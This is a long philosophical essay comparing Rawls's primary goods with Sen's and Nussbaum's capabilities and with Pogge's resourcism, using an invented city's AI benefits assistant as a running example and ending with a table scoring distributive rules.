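A language model has no class or family of its own, so some researchers have asked whether it could judge from the position that people behind a veil of ignorance only imagine. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that Rawls sought impartiality by removing identities, whereas a model might approach it by combining the views of many people. He proposes asking models and people the same questions in several conditions. The model might be given no identity, a particular one such as a poor worker, an unknown place in society, or an equal chance of every place. Comparing the last two would test whether a model distinguishes Rawls's veil from Harsanyi's. He would also use invented groups so that a model can't rely on familiar opinions about real ones. According to the abstract, the paper compares human and model judgments, but the draft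 reports no results.

Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*. In the main comparison, 29 of 33 AI groups chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum, compared with 23 of 34 human groups. The results varied with the model and the language. When the agents ran on Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximise the lowest income, compared with 4 of 33 on American models. When the agents worked in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 in English.

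These results make it hard to treat a model as an impartial judge, because a developer's choice of model or language can change which principle the model's answers favour. Models are also unreliable substitutes for human participants. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models on the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Only one model matched the average human offer.

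### Can a choice justify a principle?

Frohlich and Oppenheimer argued that philosophers reasoning alone can't anticipate what a varied group would agree on, and that agreement under impartial conditions, as in their experiments, gives a principle some ethical standing. But people can agree on something unjust. A veil removes self-interest as a source of error, but not prejudice or ignorance of what poverty is like. Even a unanimous group may never have considered what a severely disabled person needs.

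Rawls used the veil differently. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that an agreement nobody has made can't bind anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the original position is a way of working out what people's existing convictions commit them to. Someone who believes that being born rich doesn't entitle anyone to a better education should reject principles that appeal only to people who know they were born rich. On this view, the convictions built into the veil justify the principles, so a poll of students could neither establish nor refute them. A critic can challenge those convictions directly, for example by asking why people behind the veil should ignore their own ideas of a good life.

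Experiments still matter to one part of Rawls's argument, because he let the parties use general facts about psychology and economics and accepted that those facts must be true for the argument to work. His argument from the strains of commitment depends on one such claim, that people who gamble on a high average and lose will find it hard to keep their agreement. The harvesting game offers a little support for this. In study 2, only 29% of the people who chose the largest total behind the veil and then received a poor field stood by their choice.

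## What do Sen and Nussbaum mean by a capability?

Rawls's parties behind the veil of ignorance choose rules for distributing primary goods, but Sen thought primary goods were the wrong thing to compare. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) illustrated the problem with two poor people. The richer one buys and eats more food but is more undernourished, because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen thought the richer person clearly didn't have the higher standard of living.

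### Functionings and capabilities

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, getting to work or voting. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning if one chooses to. Someone who lives next door to a polling station and stays home on election day has the capability to vote but not the functioning of voting.

Sen's best-known illustration is about hunger. Suppose two people have eaten nothing for a week. One is fasting for religious reasons and has a full cupboard, while the other has no money for food. Both are equally undernourished, but only the first could have eaten. Robeyns quotes Sen's remark that fasting "is not just starving; it is choosing to starve". Sen used the term "refined functioning" for a description that includes the alternatives a person had.

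The benefits office could easily miss the same difference. Two people might qualify for a benefit and never claim it. One has savings and would rather not deal with the city. The other tried the assistant three times and gave up when it asked for a document she couldn't identify. The city's records would show no claim for either of them, although only the first had a real opportunity to make one.

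Sen and Nussbaum usually defend the focus on capabilities by appealing to freedom. A government that guarantees opportunities can leave people to choose how to live, whereas one that enforced functionings would have to make someone fasting for religious reasons eat. Some philosophers add that people with equal opportunities should take responsibility for what they do with them. Neither argument applies to infants or people with advanced dementia, who can't make such choices. Robeyns reports that most people think families and governments should secure good nutrition and health for them directly.

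### Three kinds of conversion factor

A conversion factor is a condition that decides how far a person can turn a resource into a functioning. The standard example is a bicycle, which is useful because it gets people from place to place. Robeyns sorts the conditions into three kinds:

- Personal conversion factors belong to the person, such as physical condition, reading skill or having learned to cycle as a child.
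- Social conversion factors come from the surrounding society, such as a custom that forbids women to cycle.
- Environmental conversion factors belong to the physical surroundings, such as the climate or the state of the roads.

Enjoying the bicycle is different from being able to travel on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person without legs who finds a bicycle delightful but cannot use it for transport.

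Conversion factors also help explain why the thousand slow claimants need different kinds of help. Those without a smartphone lack a resource, so the city could lend them one. Lending a phone would not help claimants who already own one but read poorly, because their difficulty is personal. Claimants with unusual claims face a social difficulty, because the city chose a system that handles only familiar patterns. A claimant whose street has no mobile signal would face an environmental one. Identifying the cause does not determine the remedy. For claimants who read poorly, the city could teach them to read, hire someone to read to them, or require less reading.

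Social conditions also affect what a person with a given income and abilities can do. Sen cites Adam Smith's observation that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, whereas a day labourer in eighteenth-century Europe would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The capability to appear in public without shame is the same in both periods, but it costs more in the later one. Rhodes Boyson, a British minister, told Parliament in 1984 that people on the American poverty line earned more than 50 times the average Indian income, and suggested that rich societies believe in poverty so that their members can feel pleased to have escaped it. Drawing on Smith's example, Sen replied that a person may need far more income in a rich country to achieve the same things, such as entertaining friends or following what others are talking about.

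By the same reasoning, a smartphone becomes a necessity, like the linen shirt, once a city moves its services onto an app. While the service counter is open, a claimant without a smartphone is at no disadvantage in using those services. When the counter closes, she loses the capability to use them, though she has the same possessions and skills as before.

### Sen's notation

Sen put these ideas into symbols, which Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, set out step by step. Let x stand for the commodities a person has. A function c converts them into their useful characteristics, so that c(x) for a bicycle includes transport. The person then uses those characteristics in some way, which Sen wrote as a function f. The result is a list of functionings:

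b = f(c(x))

Since a bicycle has the same characteristics whoever owns it, c doesn't vary between people, and we can fold it into f and write b = f(x). The person chooses f from a set F, which holds every pattern of use open to them. A person who can't cycle has no pattern in F that turns a bicycle into a ride to work. If X is the set of all the commodity bundles the person could obtain, the capability set is:

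Q = {f(x), for every f in F and every x in X}

Q contains every list of functionings the person could achieve by using anything within their means in any way open to them. The list they actually achieve is one member of Q.

Suppose two claimants each own a phone, and b records how long a claimant waits for a decision and whether she can manage without help. The one who reads well can get a decision in one week without help, or apply by post and get it in ten. The one who reads poorly can only apply by post, and she needs her nephew to read the letters. They have the same goods, x, but they differ in the ways they can use them, F, and so in their capability sets, Q.

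A technology can change a person's capability set in three ways. It can be a resource, which adds to X, as when the city lends out phones. It can change the person's characteristics, and with them F. A program that taught the second claimant to read would help her with medicine labels and tenancy agreements as well as benefit letters, and she would still be able to read after she gave back the phone. Someone who relies on an assistant for ten years, however, could lose the skill of writing a letter. A technology can also change social conditions, which alter what everyone around it can do. When the city makes the app the normal route and closes the counter, the assistant affects people who have never used it.

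Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, uses a bus line to show that one social change can affect people differently. He measures a person's position by the best outcome they can reach with the procedures available to them, so the gain from the bus line is the best outcome with it minus the best outcome without it. Someone who already owns a car may gain nothing, while someone who could not otherwise reach the next town may gain a job.

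### Options that are open together

Each member of Q is a combination of functionings, so the set also shows which opportunities a person can use together. Robeyns gives the example of a poor single parent in a society with few public services, who could take a job or look after the children properly, but can't do both. Suppose a week has 112 waking hours, and we write each option as hours of work followed by hours of childcare. The parent's Q might include (40, 30) and (0, 80), but it can't include (40, 80), which would take 120 hours. An official who checked the two opportunities separately would wrongly conclude that the parent could do both.

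For some of the nine thousand fast claimants, this may be the assistant's greatest benefit. If the old counter opened only in working hours, a parent on hourly pay had to choose between claiming and earning, whereas an app that works at midnight lets them do both.

The philosopher Bernard Williams questioned whether a resident of Los Angeles has the capability to breathe unpolluted air. In one sense she does, because she could move, but she may not be able to afford it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports his conclusion that being able to do something isn't enough to make it a capability. Considering combinations deals with much of this difficulty. If her Q includes clean air only together with unemployment and the loss of her friends, we can say so without deciding whether she "really" has the capability.

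A person's capabilities also depend on what other people choose. Basu and López-Calva describe a party with a hundred guests and ten chairs, where one chair stays empty because most guests like to stand and chat. They compare it with a train compartment that has ten seats and a hundred passengers, where one seat stays empty because nobody wants to seem rude by grabbing it. The behaviour looks the same, but the guests are free to sit and the passengers aren't. The city's postal route is somewhat like the chairs at the party. Any fast claimant may use it, but the small back office could not cope if all nine thousand did.

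### Why satisfied people may still be deprived

Adaptive preferences are wishes that people have adjusted to what they can realistically expect. Sen described beggars, landless labourers, overworked servants and subdued housewives who come to terms with their circumstances to get through the day. People who expect disappointment may lack the courage to hope, and stop wanting things that others take for granted. A measure based on fulfilled desires would then show them doing well, because they desire so little.

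Suppose claimants who wait ten weeks for a benefits decision rate the service two out of five in its first year and four out of five in its third, though their wait hasn't changed. Other claimants have got used to a decision within a week and complain when one takes nine days. If the city spent its improvement budget wherever satisfaction was lowest, the money would go to the people with the shorter wait.

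Sen counted happiness as one valuable functioning among others and accepted that people's desires are evidence of what they value, but he objected to treating either as the whole measure of well-being. He also thought economists were wrong to infer people's well-being from their choices, since people do things for a football team or a great-aunt as well as for themselves.

One complaint is that Sen was overruling people's own judgment of their lives. He replied that feeling satisfied and judging one's life good are different things. Someone can consistently say that she still values an education and has learned to be happy without one. An official who takes her contentment as proof that she needs nothing is ignoring her judgment, and paternalism begins only when someone rejects the judgment itself. This is a good reply, but officials could abuse it by labeling any inconvenient contentment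 as adaptation. Some slow claimants may really prefer the post. The city could check by showing them the faster service and asking which they would choose, though someone who has learned to distrust officials may turn down a good offer.

### Nussbaum's ten central capabilities

Sen left open which capabilities matter most. Nussbaum answered with a list of ten:

1. Life: being able to live to the end of a life of normal length.
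2. Bodily health: being able to have good health, enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: being able to move about freely, safe from violence, and to make one's own choices about sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: being able to use one's mind, with an adequate education and freedom of expression.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger without fear blighting one's development.
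6. Practical reason: being able to form one's own idea of a good life and plan for it.
7. Affiliation: being able to live with and care about others, who treat one as an equal.
8. Other species: being able to live in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: being able to laugh and enjoy recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: being able to take part in politics, hold property and seek work on equal terms with others.

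Nussbaum gives practical reason and affiliation a special role because she thinks they run through all the other capabilities. A person can have plenty to eat and still lack something important if other people decide everything for her.

Nussbaum bases her list on human dignity, arguing that a life without any one of these opportunities falls short of what dignity requires. Each capability therefore has a threshold, and a society that leaves someone below it has failed to respect that person. It has not failed an ascetic who chooses to fast, because respecting dignity includes respecting that choice. The threshold is a sufficientarian rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she has set the thresholds so high that no country yet meets them all, though she has suggested that Finland may be close.

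Nussbaum also holds that the ten capabilities have no common unit, so a surplus of one can't make up for a shortfall in another. The ten-week wait could threaten several at once. A claimant who can't buy food or pay the rent may lose bodily health, and one who must show her nephew her medical history may lose some of the protection against humiliation that Nussbaum includes under affiliation. If either capability falls below the threshold, the city can't justify the shortfall by pointing to the nine thousand people who gained or by sending the claimant a cheque. This rule gives people strong protection, but it doesn't help the city decide which shortfall to repair first when its budget covers only one. The philosopher Marcus Düwell similarly objected that a list without a ranking offers little guidance on contested moral questions.

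Nussbaum gives governments the main duty to secure the capabilities, with a role for international institutions. She wants countries to write the capabilities into their constitutions, so that citizens can demand them as entitlements. She deliberately words them in general terms and leaves each society to work out the details. For example, Germany and the United States define freedom of speech differently in law, and she thinks both definitions can secure the underlying capability.

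### Paternalism or vagueness?

Sen refused to endorse any fixed list of capabilities. He pointed out in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004) that people assess capabilities for many purposes, from measuring poverty to defining human rights, and argued that each purpose needs its own selection and weights. He thought the people concerned should settle these through public discussion, which may also change their minds. He warned against building "a mausoleum" for a final list that takes no account of what people learn later.

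Several of Nussbaum's critics accuse her of paternalism. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin found it suspicious that years of discussion across cultures had left Nussbaum's list of capabilities almost unchanged, and the economist Frances Stewart thought the list reflected the values of a contemporary American liberal. Nussbaum defends the list mainly by appeal to carefully tested intuitions, but she also gives some weight to people's "informed" desires. The feminist philosopher Alison Jaggar objected to this defense because the list's defenders decide whose desires are informed, so an objection to the list can look like evidence of the objector's ignorance.

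Nussbaum replied that she gives philosophical reasons for thinking her list the best one, but that a country's citizens should decide democratically whether to adopt it. People would also remain free not to use the capabilities. These replies largely answer the charge that she wants to impose a way of life, but they don't fully answer Jaggar, who was asking how people outside the philosophical discussion could ever show that the list was wrong. Nussbaum does accept that the list can be revised, and Jaggar wanted to justify the capabilities through a more equal discussion, not to abandon them.

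Sen, in turn, has been criticized as vague. Nussbaum argued that a just society must limit some freedoms, such as the freedom to express racist views, and so must take a position on which freedoms are good, bad or trivial. Sen wrote of the lives people "have reason to value", which Robeyns says could be interpreted in three ways. It could mean what a person has concluded is valuable, what they would conclude after proper reflection or debate, or what is valuable whatever they think. On the last reading, Sen would be open to the same charge of paternalism as Nussbaum. Robeyns also notes that he has never explained in detail how public reasoning should select capabilities.

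Sen's main defence is that he never offered a complete theory of justice. Understanding Society's *Sen on well being* (2011) quotes his point that combining functionings into a single score requires a "valuation function", which gives each functioning a weight. Sen thought people could reach useful conclusions without agreeing on exact weights. If one life is better in some respects and worse in none, it is better whatever the weights are, and people whose weights differ may still agree on a range.

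In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four people value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. All four prefer a package of one unit of literacy and two of health to a package of two units of literacy and one of health. If the second package instead has four units of literacy, the person who values literacy most prefers it, the next is indifferent, and the other two still prefer the first package. Sen would accept that the group has no common answer here, and thought it better to be "vaguely right" than "precisely wrong".

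He also had evidence of public agreement from Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley, whose questionnaires in Britain found that people largely agreed on which things were needed for a minimum standard of living. About a seventh of the population, five million adults and two and a half million children, fell below that standard. But public reasoning can fail the people who most need it. If the city consulted claimants through the app, it would hear only from those who can use the app, and even a fair vote would give the slow claimants only a tenth of the votes. Nussbaum's thresholds are most useful here, because these claimants need some protection that doesn't depend on winning the argument.

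In practice researchers have more than two options. Robeyns cites the philosopher Morten Fibieger Byskov, who found at least 14 methods of selecting capabilities in the literature. Some researchers choose whatever suits the project or the available data, some start from a basic value, as Nussbaum does with dignity, and others rely on surveys or deliberation. Many combine methods. Sabina Alkire, for example, used philosophical argument to identify broad areas of life, such as knowledge, play and religion, and then asked people affected by development projects in Pakistan what mattered to them within those areas. She found that even very poor people valued religion and taking part in social life as well as material gains. Because her method prompts participants without fixing their answers, it avoids much of the trouble with those two options, though someone still has to choose the prompts.

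### Bad options, trivial options and unused ones

If a capability is any real opportunity, then a violent husband has the capability to beat his wife. Robeyns defends a neutral definition that includes such cases, because a researcher studying domestic violence needs to know who has that power. Anyone who builds a theory of justice on this definition must then say which capabilities to promote and which to restrain.

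Parikh shows that an added capability can harm someone else. Sona offers Ravi her car for $600. She paid $500 for it and it is worth $900 to him, so the sale would leave her $100 better off and him $300. If Ravi gets a gun and takes the car by threatening her, he gains $900 and she loses $500. An expected punishment of more than $600 would make buying the car the better choice for him. The law limits what Ravi can do without being punished, and most people would call the result an improvement. So adding up capabilities without considering their effects on others would give the wrong answer.

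Trivial options create a different problem, because a tenth brand of washing powder is hardly comparable to the right to vote. Basu and López-Calva discuss a theorem by the economists Suzumura and Xu, who asked how someone might rank situations if they care about the options they had as well as the one they chose. They assumed that:

- adding the same new option to two situations doesn't change which one the person prefers;
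- when there are only two options, it doesn't matter which one the person turned down;
- for anything the person might choose, choosing it from the full range is better than choosing it from some smaller set.

Together, these assumptions imply that a person who makes the same choice in two situations must prefer whichever offered more options, however worthless the extra ones were. The second assumption is the obvious one to give up, because voting for a party when the alternative was another party isn't the same as voting for it when the alternative was prison. Sen judged a set of options by their value. When a government eradicates malaria, residents lose the "option" of living in a malarial area, but he thought their capability increased because the lives still open to them were better.

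Opportunities that nobody uses are hard to measure. Researchers can see whether people are literate or sick, but not what alternatives they had. Many therefore measure functionings instead. This loses little for basic functionings, since hardly anyone chooses to die young. The Human Development Index, which Sen developed with the economist Mahbub ul Haq in 1990, gives equal weight to longevity, schooling and national income. Sen worried that it was crude, but ul Haq persuaded him that only a single number could compete with GDP for public attention. The separate figures can also show what income alone misses. In 2010 South Africa's income per person was more than twice that of the Philippines ($9,812 against $4,002), yet life expectancy was 52 years in South Africa and 72.3 in the Philippines.

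Functionings are a poorer guide to capabilities when people have good reasons to decline an opportunity, as with voting, worship or claiming a benefit. The city could ask non-claimants about their reading, health and finances, but critics of the approach point out that collecting such details can be invasive. A simpler method would be to reopen the counter to everyone for a month and count who came. That would show how many people the assistant had been keeping away, without anyone having to prove that they read badly.

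## Should advantage be measured in primary goods or in capabilities?

A city can find out what its claimants earn much more easily than what they are able to do. Anyone who prefers capabilities therefore has to show that primary goods, Rawls's list of all-purpose means such as rights and income, leave out something that justice should count. In *Equality of What?*, Sen tried to show this.

### Equal money and unequal lives

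Sen asked how several theories would treat a disabled man who gets half as much satisfaction from any income as other people do. A utilitarian would give him less money than them, because they get more satisfaction from it. Someone who wants everyone to be equally satisfied would give him more, unless he was cheerful despite his disability. The difference principle compares people by their primary goods, so it gives him "neither more nor less" because of his disability, which Sen thought was too harsh.

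Suppose Tom and Vera each receive 100 a month in benefits from the invented city. Tom has no special costs. Vera uses a wheelchair, and repairs, taxis and help at home cost her 40, so she has 60 left for everything else. To leave them with equal amounts, the city could divide the same 200 by giving Tom 80 and Vera 120, since Vera would have 80 left after paying her costs.

They may still be unequal. Robeyns points out that a person in Vera's position has to spend money to get around, which Tom can do for nothing, and can do less with what remains, because many places have no ramp. The extra 20 a month makes up for the travel costs but not for the missing ramps.

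The same problem can arise with an AI service that costs everyone the same. The benefits assistant is free to both Tom and Vera, but suppose Vera's hands shake and the assistant closes any session after two minutes without an answer. Tom finishes his claim in half an hour, while Vera needs five evenings. They have the same legal right to use the assistant and receive the same benefit at the end. Giving Vera more money would hardly help, but removing the time limit would cost the city very little.

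Rawls worried that hard cases can distract us by arousing pity for people whose lives are far from our own. Sen replied that leaving out such cases for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also argued that the problem extends beyond hard cases, because people's needs vary with their health, the climate, their working conditions and even their body size, which affects how much food and clothing they need. If people were very similar, primary goods would be a good measure of advantage. Because they aren't, Sen thought that judging advantage by primary goods alone led to "a partially blind morality".

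Sen called the focus on primary goods a kind of fetishism, because advantage depends on the relationship between a person and their goods. But he also credited Rawls with improving on utility, since under Rawls's standard nobody gets a larger share because they need champagne and caviar to be as content as others are with a sandwich and beer. Sen saw his proposal as an extension of Rawls's, and admitted that combining capabilities into an index would be about as difficult as combining primary goods.

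### Rawls's reply

Rawls replied to Sen in *Justice as Fairness* that he had not ignored capabilities, since he had chosen the primary goods by asking what citizens need to develop and use two moral powers. These are the capacity to understand and act on principles of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. People have these powers to different degrees, but Rawls regarded everyone with enough of them to cooperate with others over a whole life as an equal citizen. He left differences in talent above that level to fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle.

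Rawls simplified by assuming that citizens' needs and capacities fall within a normal range, so that he could settle the central case before the harder ones. Someone with a large appetite or a bad memory falls within that range, and Rawls expected such people to manage with the same all-purpose means as everyone else.

Illness and accidents can temporarily take people below the normal range. Rawls left the resulting medical needs to the legislative stage, when lawmakers know how common different conditions are and what treatment costs. His index measures what people can expect over a whole life, including the assurance of medical care, so two citizens can have equal entitlements even if one later uses far more care.

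This answers more of Sen's objection than one might expect. Suppose that before Vera became disabled, she and Tom knew it would happen to one of them, but not which one. Each pays 20 into a fund, which gives 40 to whoever becomes disabled. Tom ends up with 80, and Vera has 100 − 20 + 40 = 120, or 80 after her costs. These are the same shares as before, reached without measuring anyone's capabilities. Ronald Dworkin proposed a similar test for disabilities from birth, which asks what insurance people would have bought if they hadn't known about their condition.

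The reply is weaker for people who could not cooperate in Rawls's sense even with treatment, since he explicitly set the most severe disabilities aside. Norman Daniels tried to extend the theory by arguing that fair opportunity requires society to meet health needs, so that people can choose from the normal range of life plans. *Sen's Capability Critique* (Lowry 2018) reports that Rawls cited this work favourably. Daniels's extension covers Vera if treatment or a wheelchair helps her get a job, but it is less clear what it offers someone who will never work.

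Rawls's own thought experiment, the original position, may favour Sen. Thomas Pogge, a former student of Rawls, made this argument in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* (2002), although he prefers to measure resources. He argued that the parties behind the veil of ignorance want the people they represent to succeed in their aims, and success depends on health and energy as well as money. The parties would therefore give more to people with poor health, to make sure that nobody is badly off in both respects. Pogge found this argument powerful, but avoided its conclusion by rejecting the original position.

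Rawls also objected that ranking capabilities requires taking sides on what makes a life good. Pogge called this a bad argument because nearly every way of life requires food and the ability to move about, and a list of resources can be just as partisan, for example if it includes access to Verdi's operas. *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?* notes that Sen and Nussbaum both consider their views compatible with Rawls's later philosophy, which aimed at political principles that people of different faiths could share.

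### Bad design or bad luck?

Pogge defends resourcism, the view that justice should compare people's access to goods such as rights, income and education without adjusting for natural differences between people. His main argument is that resourcists can handle most of Sen's examples. If parents feed their sons better than their daughters, a resourcist can object that the girls receive less food. Someone who earns $910 a month in Alaska may be worse off than someone who earns $900 in San Diego, but a resourcist can account for this by subtracting the cost of a heavy coat and a heated home.

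Resourcists can also justify compensating people for disadvantages that society created. Pogge's example is a city whose traffic signals are visible but make no sound. The city treats blind people worse than others, so it owes them compensation, such as free guide dogs. If it installed signals that everyone could see or hear, it might no longer owe them the dogs.

His argument applies well to the benefits assistant. The city designed the service for people who type quickly, so it has to change the design or compensate by keeping the counter open. Claimants who can't read well may have a further complaint. Pogge cited a figure of 854 million illiterate adults worldwide and blamed their illiteracy on a lack of schooling. A resourcist can trace many such difficulties to earlier deprivation and demand that the society responsible remedy them.

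Pogge thought the cause of a disability should matter. In his view, a woman disabled in a childhood traffic accident has a stronger claim than one with the same disability from a purely natural cause, because everyone who benefits from roads helped to impose the risk. Sen similarly wrote that an assault and an internal illness could reduce a person's capabilities equally, but that a theory of justice must still distinguish between them.

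The remaining disagreement is about natural differences that society did not cause. Pogge opposed compensating for them as a matter of justice, and his most distinctive objection concerns stigma. Most of us are better endowed than others in some ways and worse in others, and we rarely have reason to rank people overall. But he argued that a person who claims compensation must show that she is worse endowed overall, since the taxpayers she is addressing have weaknesses too. He imagined an official letter that begins "Dear Naturally Disfavored". He also asked whether labourers and clerks should pay extra tax to help the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was severely disabled but not less gifted than they were.

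Pogge also objected that capabilities can't provide a public standard. To compensate everyone correctly, a society would have to agree on which capabilities count, how to measure each one, how to weigh them against one another, and how much each natural trait contributes to the total. Sen thought that a partial ranking was often enough. Pogge answered that legislation has to state how much each person will receive or pay, which a partial ranking can't settle.

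Pogge's last objection is that the demands may have no limit. In his example, six people grow their own food, and one of them has a fast metabolism and needs 50 percent more food than the others. Producing the extra food takes six more hours of work a day, so he tells the other five that justice requires each of them to work an extra hour alongside him. Pogge didn't find this plausible as a demand of justice, though he thought decent people would help the man anyway, out of humanity or solidarity.

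Kelleher (2013), in *Capabilities versus Resources*, argues that resourcists can accept that a disabled person is at a disadvantage and deny only that she has a claim of justice to have it removed. Describing the disadvantage is therefore not enough to refute them. If resourcists are right, a claimant whose difficulty has a purely natural cause can ask for help, and the city may be wrong to refuse, but she can't demand it as a right.

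### How capability theorists respond

*Measuring Justice* (2010), a collection edited by Harry Brighouse and Ingrid Robeyns, includes a version of Pogge's essay and a reply by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, *Justifying the capabilities approach to justice*. Anderson argues that capabilities are objective, unlike happiness, and can therefore provide a public standard. She prefers them to resources because they are ends rather than means and are better suited to dealing with discrimination against disabled people and with individual differences that matter in a democracy. She also thinks they are a good guide for delivering public services, especially health and education.

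The point about public services is the strongest for judging the assistant. A school that gives every child the same printed textbook has shared its resources equally, but a blind pupil can't learn from hers. A head teacher has to know whether the children can learn, and the manager of a benefits office has to know whether people can claim. Pogge can reach the same conclusion by calling the printed book unequal treatment. But someone has to check what the pupils can do with their books to discover that the treatment is unequal.

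Capability theorists can also reject Pogge's claim that they must rank people overall. Because Nussbaum's thresholds are separate, a person who falls below one of them has a claim regardless of her other abilities. On this view, Hawking was entitled to a ramp because he couldn't climb stairs, whatever his talent for physics. This removes much of the stigma, but a claimant may still have to prove to an official that she can't do something. A service that works for everyone without asking for proof would avoid this, and Pogge's approach is also a reason to prefer such a service.

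The claim that capabilities are ends while resources are only means is less convincing. Kelleher imagines three children who make a flute together. One plays well and another has no other toys, but it seems fairest to give each child equal time with it, since they all helped make it. In this case, justice concerns how a means is shared. Kelleher thinks some resourcists see society's output in the same way as the flute. But he adds that the example shows only that people deserve a fair return for their contributions, and that justice may require other things too.

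He also thinks Pogge asks for too much precision. There is no exact point at which driving after a drink becomes too dangerous, but hardly anyone concludes that drunk driving isn't a matter of justice. On the cost of helping, he suggests that people may owe a reasonable response to others' shortfalls rather than a guarantee to remove them. This makes the duty less demanding, but it would let a city say it had done enough while Vera still couldn't complete her claim.

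I think capability theorists can answer the measurement objection better for services than for whole lives. A city can test a public standard such as "Most people with shaking hands can finish a claim within an hour." But nobody has produced an agreed measure of a person's total capability that could be used to set their taxes, so Pogge's objection still holds for whole lives.

### Comparing whole theories

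Pogge accuses both sides of unfair comparisons, since a good theory can use a metric that also appears in many bad ones. Sen and Nussbaum sometimes compared a sophisticated capability theory with a crude measure such as national income per person, which no serious resourcist would defend as a standard of justice. Rawls wrongly assumed that any capability theory must promote a particular way of life.

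The rule for distributing advantage can matter as much as how advantage is measured. Suppose the city can afford an improvement to the assistant that would save claimants like Tom 50 hours a year or one that would save claimants like Vera 20, but not both. Someone who counted capabilities and maximised the total would choose the first, so Vera may do better under a theory that counts primary goods and includes the insurance fund.

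A rule can also make up for something the metric leaves out. Pogge illustrates this with the formula C = L × H × N, in which a worker's contribution equals hours worked times effort times natural talent. If she contributes $20 an hour, she might be using half of a $40 capacity or a fifth of a $100 capacity, and nobody can tell which. A government therefore can't reward effort without also rewarding talent. Rawls compares incomes in relation to hours worked and gives priority to the lowest-paid position. People with less marketable talents are more likely to hold such jobs, so they benefit without anyone having to measure their talent.

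According to LibreTexts, a capability theory must also justify its principles, select capabilities, choose a distributive rule and decide what people are themselves responsible for. Sen leaves several of these questions open, so a city can't use his metric alone to determine what it owes Vera.

### What difference would it make for a technology?

Lowry argues that the two metrics agree more often than their defenders suggest. To check whether citizens have fair opportunities in Rawls's sense, a government has to look for patterns in figures on voting, graduation, employment and so on. Lowry points out that these figures also measure functionings.

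Primary goods and capabilities differ in how they treat social and personal life. Rawls didn't want the state to define success there, so he treated income and wealth as adequate evidence of what people can do. In Lowry's example, a Rawlsian can value access to a café as a place to work or organise politically, but not simply as a place to enjoy with friends. A capability theorist can also count that enjoyment, provided the public has agreed that it matters.

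Four cases show how this affects the judgment of a technology:

| Case | Someone using primary goods would check | Someone using capabilities would check | Likely disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects qualified applicants from poor areas | Jobs and pay by social background | Whether equally qualified people can get the jobs | Little |
| The benefits assistant makes some people give up their claims | Who receives the money due to them | Who can complete a claim | Little |
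| A claimant receives the full sum but needs her nephew to read the letters | Her income and legal rights | Whether she can claim without revealing private matters | Considerable, unless the dependence damages her standing as a citizen |
| A free voice assistant for calling friends can't understand people who stammer | Its price and who may use it | Who can make a call with it | Considerable |

Measuring primary goods usually requires less new information, since governments already hold records of income, employment and legal rights. Measuring capabilities requires evidence of what happens when different people try to use a service. Lowry suggests inferring capabilities from patterns in what people achieve. If about one claimant in ten abandons the assistant in every group, most people probably have a real opportunity to use it. If four in ten claimants with shaking hands abandon it, the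 city should look for an obstacle. To find this pattern, the city needs to know which claimants have shaking hands, and someone must first have decided that being able to claim matters.

Pogge accepts that such evidence is useful even to resourcists. If people above the official poverty line are malnourished, the line may be too low, or some families may be sharing food unequally. He objects only to using capabilities as the final measure of who is owed what.

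Pogge also shows that capability figures can hide large gaps in income. The United Nations' Human Development Index converts income to a logarithmic scale. Using figures from its 2002 report, Pogge calculated that average income in the United States was 77 times that of India at market exchange rates, and 14.5 times after adjusting for prices. On the index's income scale, the ratio was only 1.83. The smaller ratio may better reflect what the extra money does for people's lives, but it obscures how much rich countries could afford to give. Similarly, evidence about capabilities can show that Vera needs more help, but the city has to look at incomes to decide whether Tom should pay for it.

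## Which rule should govern how advantages are shared?

After the city decides which advantages to count, it must still decide how they should be shared. Suppose it sorts its claimants into three groups of equal size and scores how well each fares on its chosen metric. Under the old office, the groups scored 10, 20 and 40. The developers now offer four designs for the assistant, W, X, Y and Z, and each would change the scores differently.

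Each extra unit in these scores represents a roughly equal benefit whoever receives it, as in Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995). An extra pound usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so if the scores were sums of money, we couldn't tell whether a benefit of the same size matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

### Five rules and four designs

Call the scores x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, where n is the number of groups.

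- Greatest total: choose the design with the largest x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Utilitarians apply this rule to well-being.
- Strict equality: choose a design in which x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ. To rank unequal designs, we also need a measure of inequality, such as the gap between the highest and lowest scores.
- Maximin: choose the design with the largest min(x₁, …, xₙ). A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on.
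- Prioritarian sum: choose the design with the largest f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ), where f rises with x but more and more slowly. The same benefit then adds more to the sum when it goes to someone with a lower score.
- Sufficiency: choose a design in which every score is at least s, the threshold for having enough.

| Design | Scores | Total | Lowest | Gap | All at 15 or more? | Sum of √x | Sum of −1/x |
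|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old office | 10, 20, 40 | 70 | 10 | 30 | No | 14.0 | −0.175 |
| W | 12, 30, 90 | 132 | 12 | 78 | No | 18.4 | −0.128 |
| X | 16, 28, 50 | 94 | 16 | 34 | Yes | 16.4 | −0.118 |
| Y | 18, 21, 30 | 69 | 18 | 12 | Yes | 14.3 | −0.137 |
| Z | 14, 14, 14 | 42 | 14 | 0 | No | 11.2 | −0.214 |

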